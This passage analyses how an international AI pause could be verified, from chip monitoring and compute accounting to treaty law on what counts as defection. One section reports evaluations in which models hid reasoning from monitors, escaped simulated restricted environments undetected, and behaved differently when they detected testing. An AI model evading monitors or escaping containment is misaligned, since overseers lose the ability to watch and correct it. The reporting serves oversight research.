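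Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A link that carried one megabyte a second would be ample for a group producing 60,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each, but the gradients for a model with 100 billion parameters come to about 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to cross it. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step. Better methods for training across distant sites would make this limit less effective.

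Inspectors could also check the operator's account of what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-evident devices that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip. Inspectors would compare the samples with the declared code. They could re-run part of the work in a data center that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched.

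*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a less intrusive design, which puts a gateway between the data center and the outside world. The gateway would store a hash and the time of all traffic passing through it, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched these records. The gateway would not record traffic between chips.

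These checks could support compute accounting, in which an operator shows that its verified work adds up to all the computing its chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) suggests using this to prove that no run above a given size took place. The method works best for the largest runs. If inspectors can verify 98 percent of a month's work on 10,000 H100s, the other 2 percent is 144,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. That is a tiny fraction of a frontier training run, but twice the draft treaty's cap on post-training.

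None of this is ready to support a treaty. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development, although inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They expected power readings to be hard to interpret if a well-resourced state tried to cheat. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that they hold in a working data center with thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart also focused on pre-training, which is easier to recognize than reinforcement learning.

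### Why reinforcement learning blurs the signal

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating rollouts and updating the model, and most of the chips may only generate rollouts. A sensor on one of those chips would record something very close to ordinary inference, because the chip is running the model and draws about the same power whether the text goes to a customer or into the next update.

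The rhythm may also be much slower. A training step that waits for rollouts of 14,000 tokens, generated at 50 tokens a second, takes nearly five minutes. A meter would record a long period of generation and then a short burst of training. Kimpson and colleagues looked for cycles of about one second and did not simulate reinforcement learning.

Sensors on individual chips would have a better chance of catching the updates. In a fairly similar test by Kimpson, training and inference took turns on one chip, and the monitor found every training episode. But that test treated all training as forbidden, so the monitor learned from recordings of permitted work that contained none. If a pause allowed some reinforcement learning, the recordings would have to include it, and the monitor would learn to treat training as normal. When Kimpson added training to the recordings, the monitor began to miss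 hidden training.

Limits on bandwidth wouldn't solve the problem either, since a substantial run can fit inside one group of chips. 128 H100s running at 10 to 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10^23 FLOP in three weeks to three months. Inspectors would therefore need the operator's code and logs to determine which rollouts belonged to which run, how many the developer discarded and whether one run continued another. Re-running declared work would help more than power readings, because the declared code shows where the generated text goes.

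### Checking restrictions on research

Sensors are even less useful for identifying forbidden research, because an experiment with a new training method for chatbots may use chips in the same way as one for weather forecasting. Scher therefore lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify research restrictions, without trying to decide which research to restrict.

The list is meant to deal with covert state projects, established organizations and researchers with few resources. A covert project might have excellent security and secret data centers. Established organizations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are known to inspectors and generally obey the law. Scher expects academics and others with few resources to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI.

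| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review by AI, registered research plans, tests for unexplained capability gains |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of inference content |
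| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of models that can do AI research, and securing algorithms and data |

Five of the mechanisms, including all three in the last group, aim to prevent violations rather than find them.

Scher concedes that the smallest experiments would probably escape notice, and calls a cluster of about eight H100s, enough for much past algorithmic research, "effectively undetectable". Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though the paper doesn't analyze the question in detail. Larger experiments would be easier to find.

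Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence the most effective sources of information about covert projects. A whistleblower could report a project that has no visible data center, and governments already know how to run whistleblower programs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international program might also have to offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could follow up a report with a search at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but none has ever used it.

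Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a small, voluntary version of this. An auditor could ask why a customer-service project needs a thousand chips, or why a team's experiments no longer match its registered plan. Registering plans in advance would also make it harder to pass off a deliberate violation as an accident, though some cases would remain unclear because researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to.

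Auditors couldn't read all the code that a frontier company now produces, much of it written by AI. Scher suggests having another AI system screen the code, experiment logs and research documents. To protect trade secrets, the system could flag a program that contains a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the algorithm. Both sides would have to be confident that the system examined everything and interpreted it correctly, and that nobody could manipulate it. Similar tools already check code for bugs and security flaws, so this could be ready sooner than many of the hardware methods.

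Inspectors could test models for unexplained capability gains. If compute and research are both restricted, models shouldn't improve much, so a large improvement suggests undeclared activity. For example, a model's score on a programming test might rise from 50 to 60 percent. If the hash of its parameters is unchanged, the gain came from more inference or better agent software. If the hash has changed, inspectors could test the old and new versions with the same tools and number of tokens, then look for a declared training run that would account for the remaining difference.

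Such tests work only on models that inspectors can obtain. Researchers also can't accurately predict how much a given amount of training should improve a model, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

Several of these mechanisms depend on people, so they would weaken if AI systems took over the research. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Once AI systems can do most of the work, though, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model. Scher regards undeclared data centers as the hardest problem and is unsure how well governments could verify research restrictions overall.

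### Monitoring how models are used

Inference is easier to record than research, at least when the company running the model cooperates. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor use, seven check that records or claims are true, and seven restrict what a model or its users can do. Fifteen already have a commercial basis in services from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

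Providers already count the tokens in each request for billing, including reasoning tokens, and link requests to customer accounts. During a pause, the same records could show how much inference a laboratory's own researchers used and whether that amount had risen sharply. The other side would still have to trust that the records were complete.

Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. Against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, Ansari rated none adequate and 17 inadequate. The other three offered partial protection: proof from secure hardware that a particular model is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on how much each account can use. The 17 inadequate mechanisms depend on an honest operator, but a state with its own data center controls the records. The ratings are largely one person's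 judgment, although a second rater who assessed seven of the mechanisms agreed exactly on five.

Commercial logs would help a government supervise its own companies more than they would reassure a rival. To rely on them, the rival would need an independent check, such as counting the chips at the site and comparing the logs with the total work those chips could have done.

Counting tokens also doesn't reveal what they are used for. Scher proposes using AI classifiers to check prompts, tool use and answers for signs of restricted research. AI companies already use similar classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse, and extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered every relevant chip.

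### When the reasoning isn't written down

Reading inference content is most informative when a model writes out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that written reasoning and other aids to oversight are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

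In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

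An inspector might therefore see a request and a finished experimental design but little of the reasoning that connects them. For now, the loss is only partial, because an AI research project usually takes much longer than 40 minutes and leaves behind code and records of tool use and training runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that requires long reasoning. Inspectors would do better to focus on models' actions than on their explanations.

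Monitoring only a model's actions has its own limits. AISI had models try to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of trials in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

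Written reasoning is so useful for distillation that each company would also have reason to keep it from the other side's inspectors. A classifier inside the data center could read the reasoning and report only suspected violations, but both governments would have to trust the classifier.

A pause on pre-training might slow part of the decline in monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower pre-training loss were better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write. If a pause stopped pre-training but allowed these other kinds of training, inspectors could find written reasoning less reliable each year even though the base models stayed the same.

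## When a rival's gray-zone work counts as defection

Even perfect monitoring would only establish what a rival did. If inspectors proved that a laboratory had put one model through thirty short rounds of reinforcement learning, the two governments could agree on every detail and still disagree about whether this was cheating. They might count as defection only what the agreement's text forbids, or anything that defeats the purpose of the pause, or only work that materially improves capability. They might also expect such work from each other, match it, and not treat it as defection.

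If gray-zone work counts as defection in a simple reciprocal pause, the other side may restart its own training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by letting a state with credible evidence of illegal work toward superintelligence sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The draft presumes that unauthorized work above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a dispute over how to count rollouts could in principle lead to a military strike.

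### Only what the text forbids

Under this answer, a side that stays within the written limits has complied, however much its models improve. Both sides know in advance what counts as defection. Scher and colleagues favor numerical caps partly because a number leaves less room for conflicting interpretations than a word like "dangerous".

The first nuclear test ban treaty, signed in 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union then each carried out hundreds of underground tests, and neither treated the other's tests as a breach.

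A purely textual rule lets developers exploit loopholes. For example, splitting a long reinforcement-learning run into thirty legal ones would not count as defection. The rule can also be too harsh, because a run that exceeded the cap by 1 percent through a counting error would count as defection. American and Soviet negotiators dealt with that problem in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and would not count as violations. A pause agreement could treat small overshoots the same way if the developer reported them promptly.

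### Whatever defeats the purpose

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets general rules for treaties between states, gives some support to a broader answer. Article 26 requires the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Under Article 31, they must give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that good faith requires parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that lets it achieve its purpose.

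Purpose can therefore settle an ambiguous term. For example, under the draft treaty's definition of a training run, thirty linked rounds of reinforcement learning could be one process or thirty. If the developer split the training into rounds to avoid the cap, a good-faith reading would probably treat them as one process.

It is much harder to argue that something the text plainly allows, such as running an existing model for longer, defeats the agreement's purpose. The Court has occasionally accepted such an argument. In 1986 it found that the United States, by mining Nicaragua's ports and attacking its territory, had acted to deprive a friendship treaty between the two countries of its object and purpose, regardless of whether it had breached any particular article. But some judges dissented, and few gray-zone activities are as plainly hostile as mining a harbor.

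The parties would also have to agree on the treaty's purpose. The draft treaty's preamble refers both to preventing artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to preserving access to the benefits of AI. Its first article bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". An accused state could argue that the phrase "as described in this Agreement" confines the ban to the specific limits in later articles.

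Article 60 of the Vienna Convention sets out when one state's breach of a treaty releases others from their obligations. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or terminate the treaty, in whole or in part. A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. In a treaty with many members, a state can suspend its own obligations if the breach especially affects it, or if the breach radically changes every member's position, a condition that fits arms control well.

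Under this definition, whether a breach is material depends mainly on the importance of the provision violated, not the size of the gain, which has an odd result for a pause. A post-training run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP could be a material breach of the draft treaty even if it achieved nothing, because the cap is central to the agreement. Unrestricted inference would not be a material breach even if it produced a large improvement, because it violates no provision.

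Exercising the right to suspend also takes time. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014, declared a material breach in December 2018 and left the treaty in August 2019. The Vienna Convention requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, they become about 1.8 times better in three months. For smaller breaches, customary law allows proportionate countermeasures, which might mean withholding one kind of inspection data while the rest of the pause stays in force.

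### Pledges that are not treaties

The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements that states make under international law. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. The International Court of Justice has also treated Article 31 and much of Article 60 as customary law. A formal US-Chinese pause treaty would therefore fall under roughly these standards.

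If the pause rested on a joint political statement, either side could end it for any reason, without having to show a material breach. The State Department considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a set of political commitments, and the United States left it in 2018 without having to show such a breach. A political statement would be easier to agree on than a binding treaty, but "defection" would mean whatever the other government found intolerable.

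A state can sometimes bind itself legally through a public promise, without any agreement with another state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding, because France had shown that it intended to be bound. A president's announcement of an AI pause could have the same effect if the wording were firm enough. A promise conditional on a rival's restraint would bind only while the condition held, so it would still matter which actions by the rival broke that condition.

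Treaty law doesn't apply to Anthropic's offer to pause if other frontier developers do, because Anthropic is a company. Companies could sign a contract that used the same standards and named an arbitrator, though competition law might restrict what they could agree to. Without a contract, each company would decide for itself whether its rivals were acting in good faith.

### Only a material gain in capability

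A rule based on capability targets the result that rivals fear. It would exclude harmless technical breaches and cover any route to a better model, including ones nobody had thought of when the agreement was signed. It would still need agreed tests and a margin for noise in their results.

A rule that judges defection by whether a model improved gives strange results when luck plays a part. A secret training run of 10^25 FLOP would not count as defection if it failed to produce a better model. Few governments would accept that, since a rival that has cheated once and failed is likely to try again. The rule would also count a security repair as defection if it happened to make the model better at programming.

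A margin that resets each month also compounds. If the rule ignored monthly improvements worth less than a 20 percent increase in training compute, a developer that stayed just inside the margin would gain the equivalent of an almost ninefold increase in training compute over a year (1.2^12 ≈ 8.9). A margin measured from the start of the pause avoids this, but a developer that used the whole margin in the first month could then make no further improvements without exceeding it.

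A pause agreement could also define a material gain by how much closer it brings a side to a dangerous capability. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, and inspectors could calculate that time from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium. No similar calculation exists for AI, because researchers don't know which capability levels are dangerous or how long a given laboratory would need to reach them.

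### Work that both sides expect and match

The last answer is to treat gray-zone work much as governments treat spying. Each side assumes that the other does it, does it too, and complains only about unusual cases. Neither side has to prove what a small experiment was for, and a surprising test score doesn't put the pause at risk. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects defection, because each side gives up an advantage trusting the other to do the same. Less trust is needed when both sides do gray-zone work, since each keeps the gains from its own.

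Whether such matching is acceptable depends on what the pause is for. If two rivals only want to avoid losing ground to each other, and both become ten times more efficient in a year, neither has fallen behind. But if they paused because they feared what more capable AI might do, the same gains bring both closer to that danger. Matching also assumes that the two sides can match each other, which they can't in late 2026.

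### Which side each line favors

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Dan Wang gives a similar ratio of roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and puts the American lead in models at six to nine months.

China's share looks smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Smugglers had probably brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by then (Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would bring China's total to about two million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, split roughly evenly between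 research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

The gap in new chips is wider still. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

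A low limit on training compute makes much of this advantage irrelevant to any single new model. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours. The United States could do many more runs of this size, but the treaty would prohibit larger ones.

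Unrestricted inference makes the extra chips valuable again. With seven times the computing power, American laboratories could run seven times as many agents or let each one work seven times as long. By Ord's rule of thumb, seven times the inference improves a model about as much as four times the training compute (7^0.7 ≈ 3.9), as long as the model hasn't reached a plateau. The advantage would grow each year that Nvidia outproduced Huawei, unless the agreement also limited chip production. The draft treaty would let its governing council impose such a limit.

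Distillation favors China, because the side with the weaker models has more to learn from the other's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Unrestricted algorithmic research also tends to help the side with fewer chips, since better methods substitute for hardware and many experiments need little compute. This advantage is less certain because, in Tadepalli's formula, seven times the compute for experiments makes progress 2.4 times as fast, so American laboratories might discover more. China would benefit most from published research and from work its own researchers can do on modest clusters.

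Washington would therefore have reason to propose unrestricted inference, strict limits on algorithmic research and a ban on distilling a rival's models, while keeping export controls. Beijing would have reason to propose a cap on total computing power or on inference used for AI research, no limits on research, distillation or open models, and relief from export controls. Each could sincerely present its list as a safety measure. Even a ban on everything would favor the United States by preserving its lead.

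The United States could limit how much inference its laboratories use for AI research in exchange for China stopping unauthorized distillation of American models. American companies can look for distillation in their own account records, but China would need access to American data centers to check what the AI agents there were doing. China would probably want that access before it made any concessions.

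### What twelve months of permitted work could add

The size of the gray zone affects how much either side should worry about it. The table gives low and high values for that size over one year, in compute-equivalent gains. These values assume that the pause stops large training runs but leaves research legal.

| Activity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic research | 3 | 60 | The range of yearly rates that Barnett cites |
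| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1 | 10 | Low: the model is already near its ceiling. High: early reasoning models on some tests |
| Distillation | 1 | 10 | Low: no better teacher exists. High: the discount that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed |
| Ten times as much inference | 3 | 10 | The range behind Ord's rule |

Multiplying the figures in each column gives a gain of 9 in the low case and 60,000 in the high case, but the high figure is meaningless because the rows overlap. Scher's 60-fold rate compares models that had already benefited from reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning. If distillation supplied a factor of 4 within the 60, everything else supplied 15. Multiplying 60 by another 4 would count distillation twice. The figure of 10 for reinforcement learning has the same problem, because early reasoning models improved partly by writing longer answers.

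The gains from different methods can also overlap. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 5 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning might raise this to 50 percent, a factor of 10. If the original model instead made fifty independent attempts, at least one would succeed 92 percent of the time, a factor of 18. Combining the two methods can't produce a factor of 180, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues' S-curves flatten for a similar reason, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap among algorithmic improvements.

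A more defensible range for a year of permitted work is therefore a factor of 3 to 60, with about 10 in the middle. Extra inference could raise the total on a few important tasks. That total might reach 9 in the low case, where the factor of 3 covers only pre-training methods, and would be well below 600 in the high case.

This range mainly describes how fast a follower can catch up. After a year, a new model trained at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained today with 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, still less than the largest existing runs used. The strongest existing models could improve only through capped post-training, better software and more inference, and nobody has a good estimate of how much that would add in a year.

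The pause would still prevent considerable progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used for frontier training grew four- to fivefold a year. Stopping growth of 4.5-fold a year would remove about 58 percent of yearly progress in the low case and 27 percent in the high case, measured in logarithms so that the factors can be added. The high case probably overstates what would remain, because its 60-fold rate comes from years when new and larger teacher models kept appearing.

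### How a wide permitted zone affects suspicion

If permitted work can produce large gains, a sudden jump in a rival's test scores is weak evidence of cheating. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation (V) after observing a jump (J):

P(V | J) = P(J | V) × P(V) / [P(J | V) × P(V) + P(J | not V) × P(not V)]

All the inputs that follow are illustrative. Suppose that before seeing any scores, one side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheat would show a jump 60 percent of the time. If the pause permits so much that an honest rival would also show one 20 percent of the time, the probability of a violation after a jump is:

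0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25 percent

Narrowing the permitted zone makes the same jump in test scores much stronger evidence of defection. If the terms are tight enough that honest work produces a jump only 5 percent of the time, the probability of defection after a jump is 0.06 / 0.105, or 57 percent.

A side should end the pause when the probability that its rival has violated it exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from ending the pause when the rival has complied and M is the harm from tolerating a real violation. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, so a jump would justify ending the pause under the tight terms but not under the loose ones. If tolerating a violation is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25 percent and even the loose terms become unstable.

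A rival's explanation for a jump in its score can shift the probability of a violation more than the jump itself did. Suppose an honest rival could trace the jump to declared work 90 percent of the time, and a cheating rival could fake such an explanation 30 percent of the time. Under the loose terms, a good explanation would lower the probability of a violation from 25 percent back to 10 percent, and failure to give one would raise it to 70 percent. Under the tight terms, the two resulting probabilities would be 31 and 90 percent.

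The 57 percent also needs careful reading, because more kinds of people can violate a pause that forbids more kinds of work. A violation might be a secret state program or a few engineers who kept improving an optimizer after the law changed. Only a state program would be a strong reason to resume large training runs.

### Asking for an explanation

Under the draft treaty, a party with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the concerned party can ask the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to help resolve it. The council could then require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

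The deadlines suit a fast-moving field, but the council could easily deadlock. Its decisions require consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection (a short-notice search of a suspected site). The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

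The draft also does not let an injured state resume training while the breach lasts. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters. These barriers would discourage a state from leaving over a small dispute. They might also make a government hesitate to join, since it could be bound by limits that its rival was ignoring. A reciprocal pause would probably need a response stronger than waiting but short of withdrawal, such as a right to match the rival's disputed work until the two sides settle the question.

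### The case for a wide ban

A narrow pause weakens as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues argue that this might happen without warning. If algorithms improved at a steady threefold a year, governments could see their thresholds becoming outdated and lower them. But a single discovery that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could get around the thresholds before anyone reacted, and a different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips could make them irrelevant.

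A narrow pause also redirects competition. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, and the naval powers competed in building cruisers until they limited those too in 1930. Laboratories barred from large training runs would have staff, chips and money free for whatever remained legal.

A research ban could slow this considerably. If it cut research effort to a tenth and the pace slowed in proportion to the square root of effort, as in the earlier example, the one-year range of 3 to 60 would fall to between 1.4 and 3.7.

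Critics can reply that a formal ban doesn't guarantee that effort will fall equally on both sides. Nobody knows how to find every cluster of eight H100s, so a state that obeyed the ban could lose ground to one that kept a small secret program. Supporters can answer that the law influences researchers as well as controlling chips. Most researchers want legal, paid work, and a secret program that can't recruit openly or publish will usually be slower than an open one. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference adopted voluntary guidelines that barred certain dangerous recombinant DNA experiments, which suggests that scientists sometimes accept limits even without inspectors.

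### The case for a narrow ban

A rule that nobody can verify may produce more accusations than compliance, and so can a rule with a clear numerical limit if the measurements are poor. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Seismic waves pass more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than under Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found the measurements consistent with Soviet compliance. A dispute over a score on a programming test would be much harder to resolve than one over the size of an explosion.

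A wide ban would also cover many people who pose no threat. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If 1 percent of these attendees did something that looked like restricted research in a given year, inspectors would have 700 cases to examine, while the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. There is some precedent for the burden on ordinary science. The US government used arms-export rules to restrict the development and use of cryptography until 1996, although banks and businesses needed it.

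The argument against exempting research from the pause is that an exemption doesn't make the resulting capabilities any safer. The 1963 test ban reduced fallout but did little to stop the development of new warheads, because testing moved underground. Barnett's argument for restricting research in any pause longer than a few months also applies here.

Negotiators could prohibit a wide range of research under each country's own law while allowing only a short list of serious, checkable acts to end the pause. Local police would then handle an unauthorized experiment at a university. A hidden data center, a large undeclared run or a government's refusal to explain a major jump in AI capability would entitle the other side to respond.

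### Six cases

The table applies the four answers to specific cases, using the draft treaty's wording. For the third answer, it assumes the two sides have agreed on a margin of five percentage points on a set of tests.

| Case | Only what the text forbids | Whatever defeats the purpose | Only a material gain | Expected and matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory uses experiments below 10^22 FLOP to find a method that cuts training compute to a third | Disputed: the saving may not be "dramatic" | Defection | Not until a model improves | Not defection |
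| A developer secretly puts one model through thirty linked reinforcement-learning runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each | Disputed: one process or thirty | Defection | Defection if scores rise by more than the margin | Not defection |
| A company fine-tunes its model on 16 million answers obtained from a rival's model through fake accounts | Not defection | Disputed: the follower gains but the frontier doesn't move | Defection if scores rise by more than the margin | Not defection, though the leader can't match it |
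| A government runs an unchanged model with 100 times the usual inference to find flaws in a rival's networks | Not defection | Disputed: there is no new model, but the results are much stronger | Depends on whether the tests allow extra inference | Not defection, though the side with fewer chips can't match it |
| An approved run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP fixes security flaws and raises programming scores by eight points | Not defection | Not defection | Defection | Not defection |
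| A state hides a run of 10^25 FLOP that fails to produce a better model | Defection | Defection | Not defection | Defection: this is outside the gray zone |

The last two cases are a strong argument against judging by capability alone, since that rule would count an approved repair as defection and excuse a hidden run. A jump in scores is better treated as a reason to ask questions. Considering purpose as well as the text helps most with the thirty linked runs, which total 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the cap, and were split for no apparent reason except to avoid it.

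Secrecy makes that case worse. If the developer had announced all thirty runs in advance and described them as separate updates, its rival could have objected after the first one, and the two sides would have disagreed about how to count them. A rival that learns of the runs a year later from a whistleblower has good reason to wonder what else the developer has hidden.
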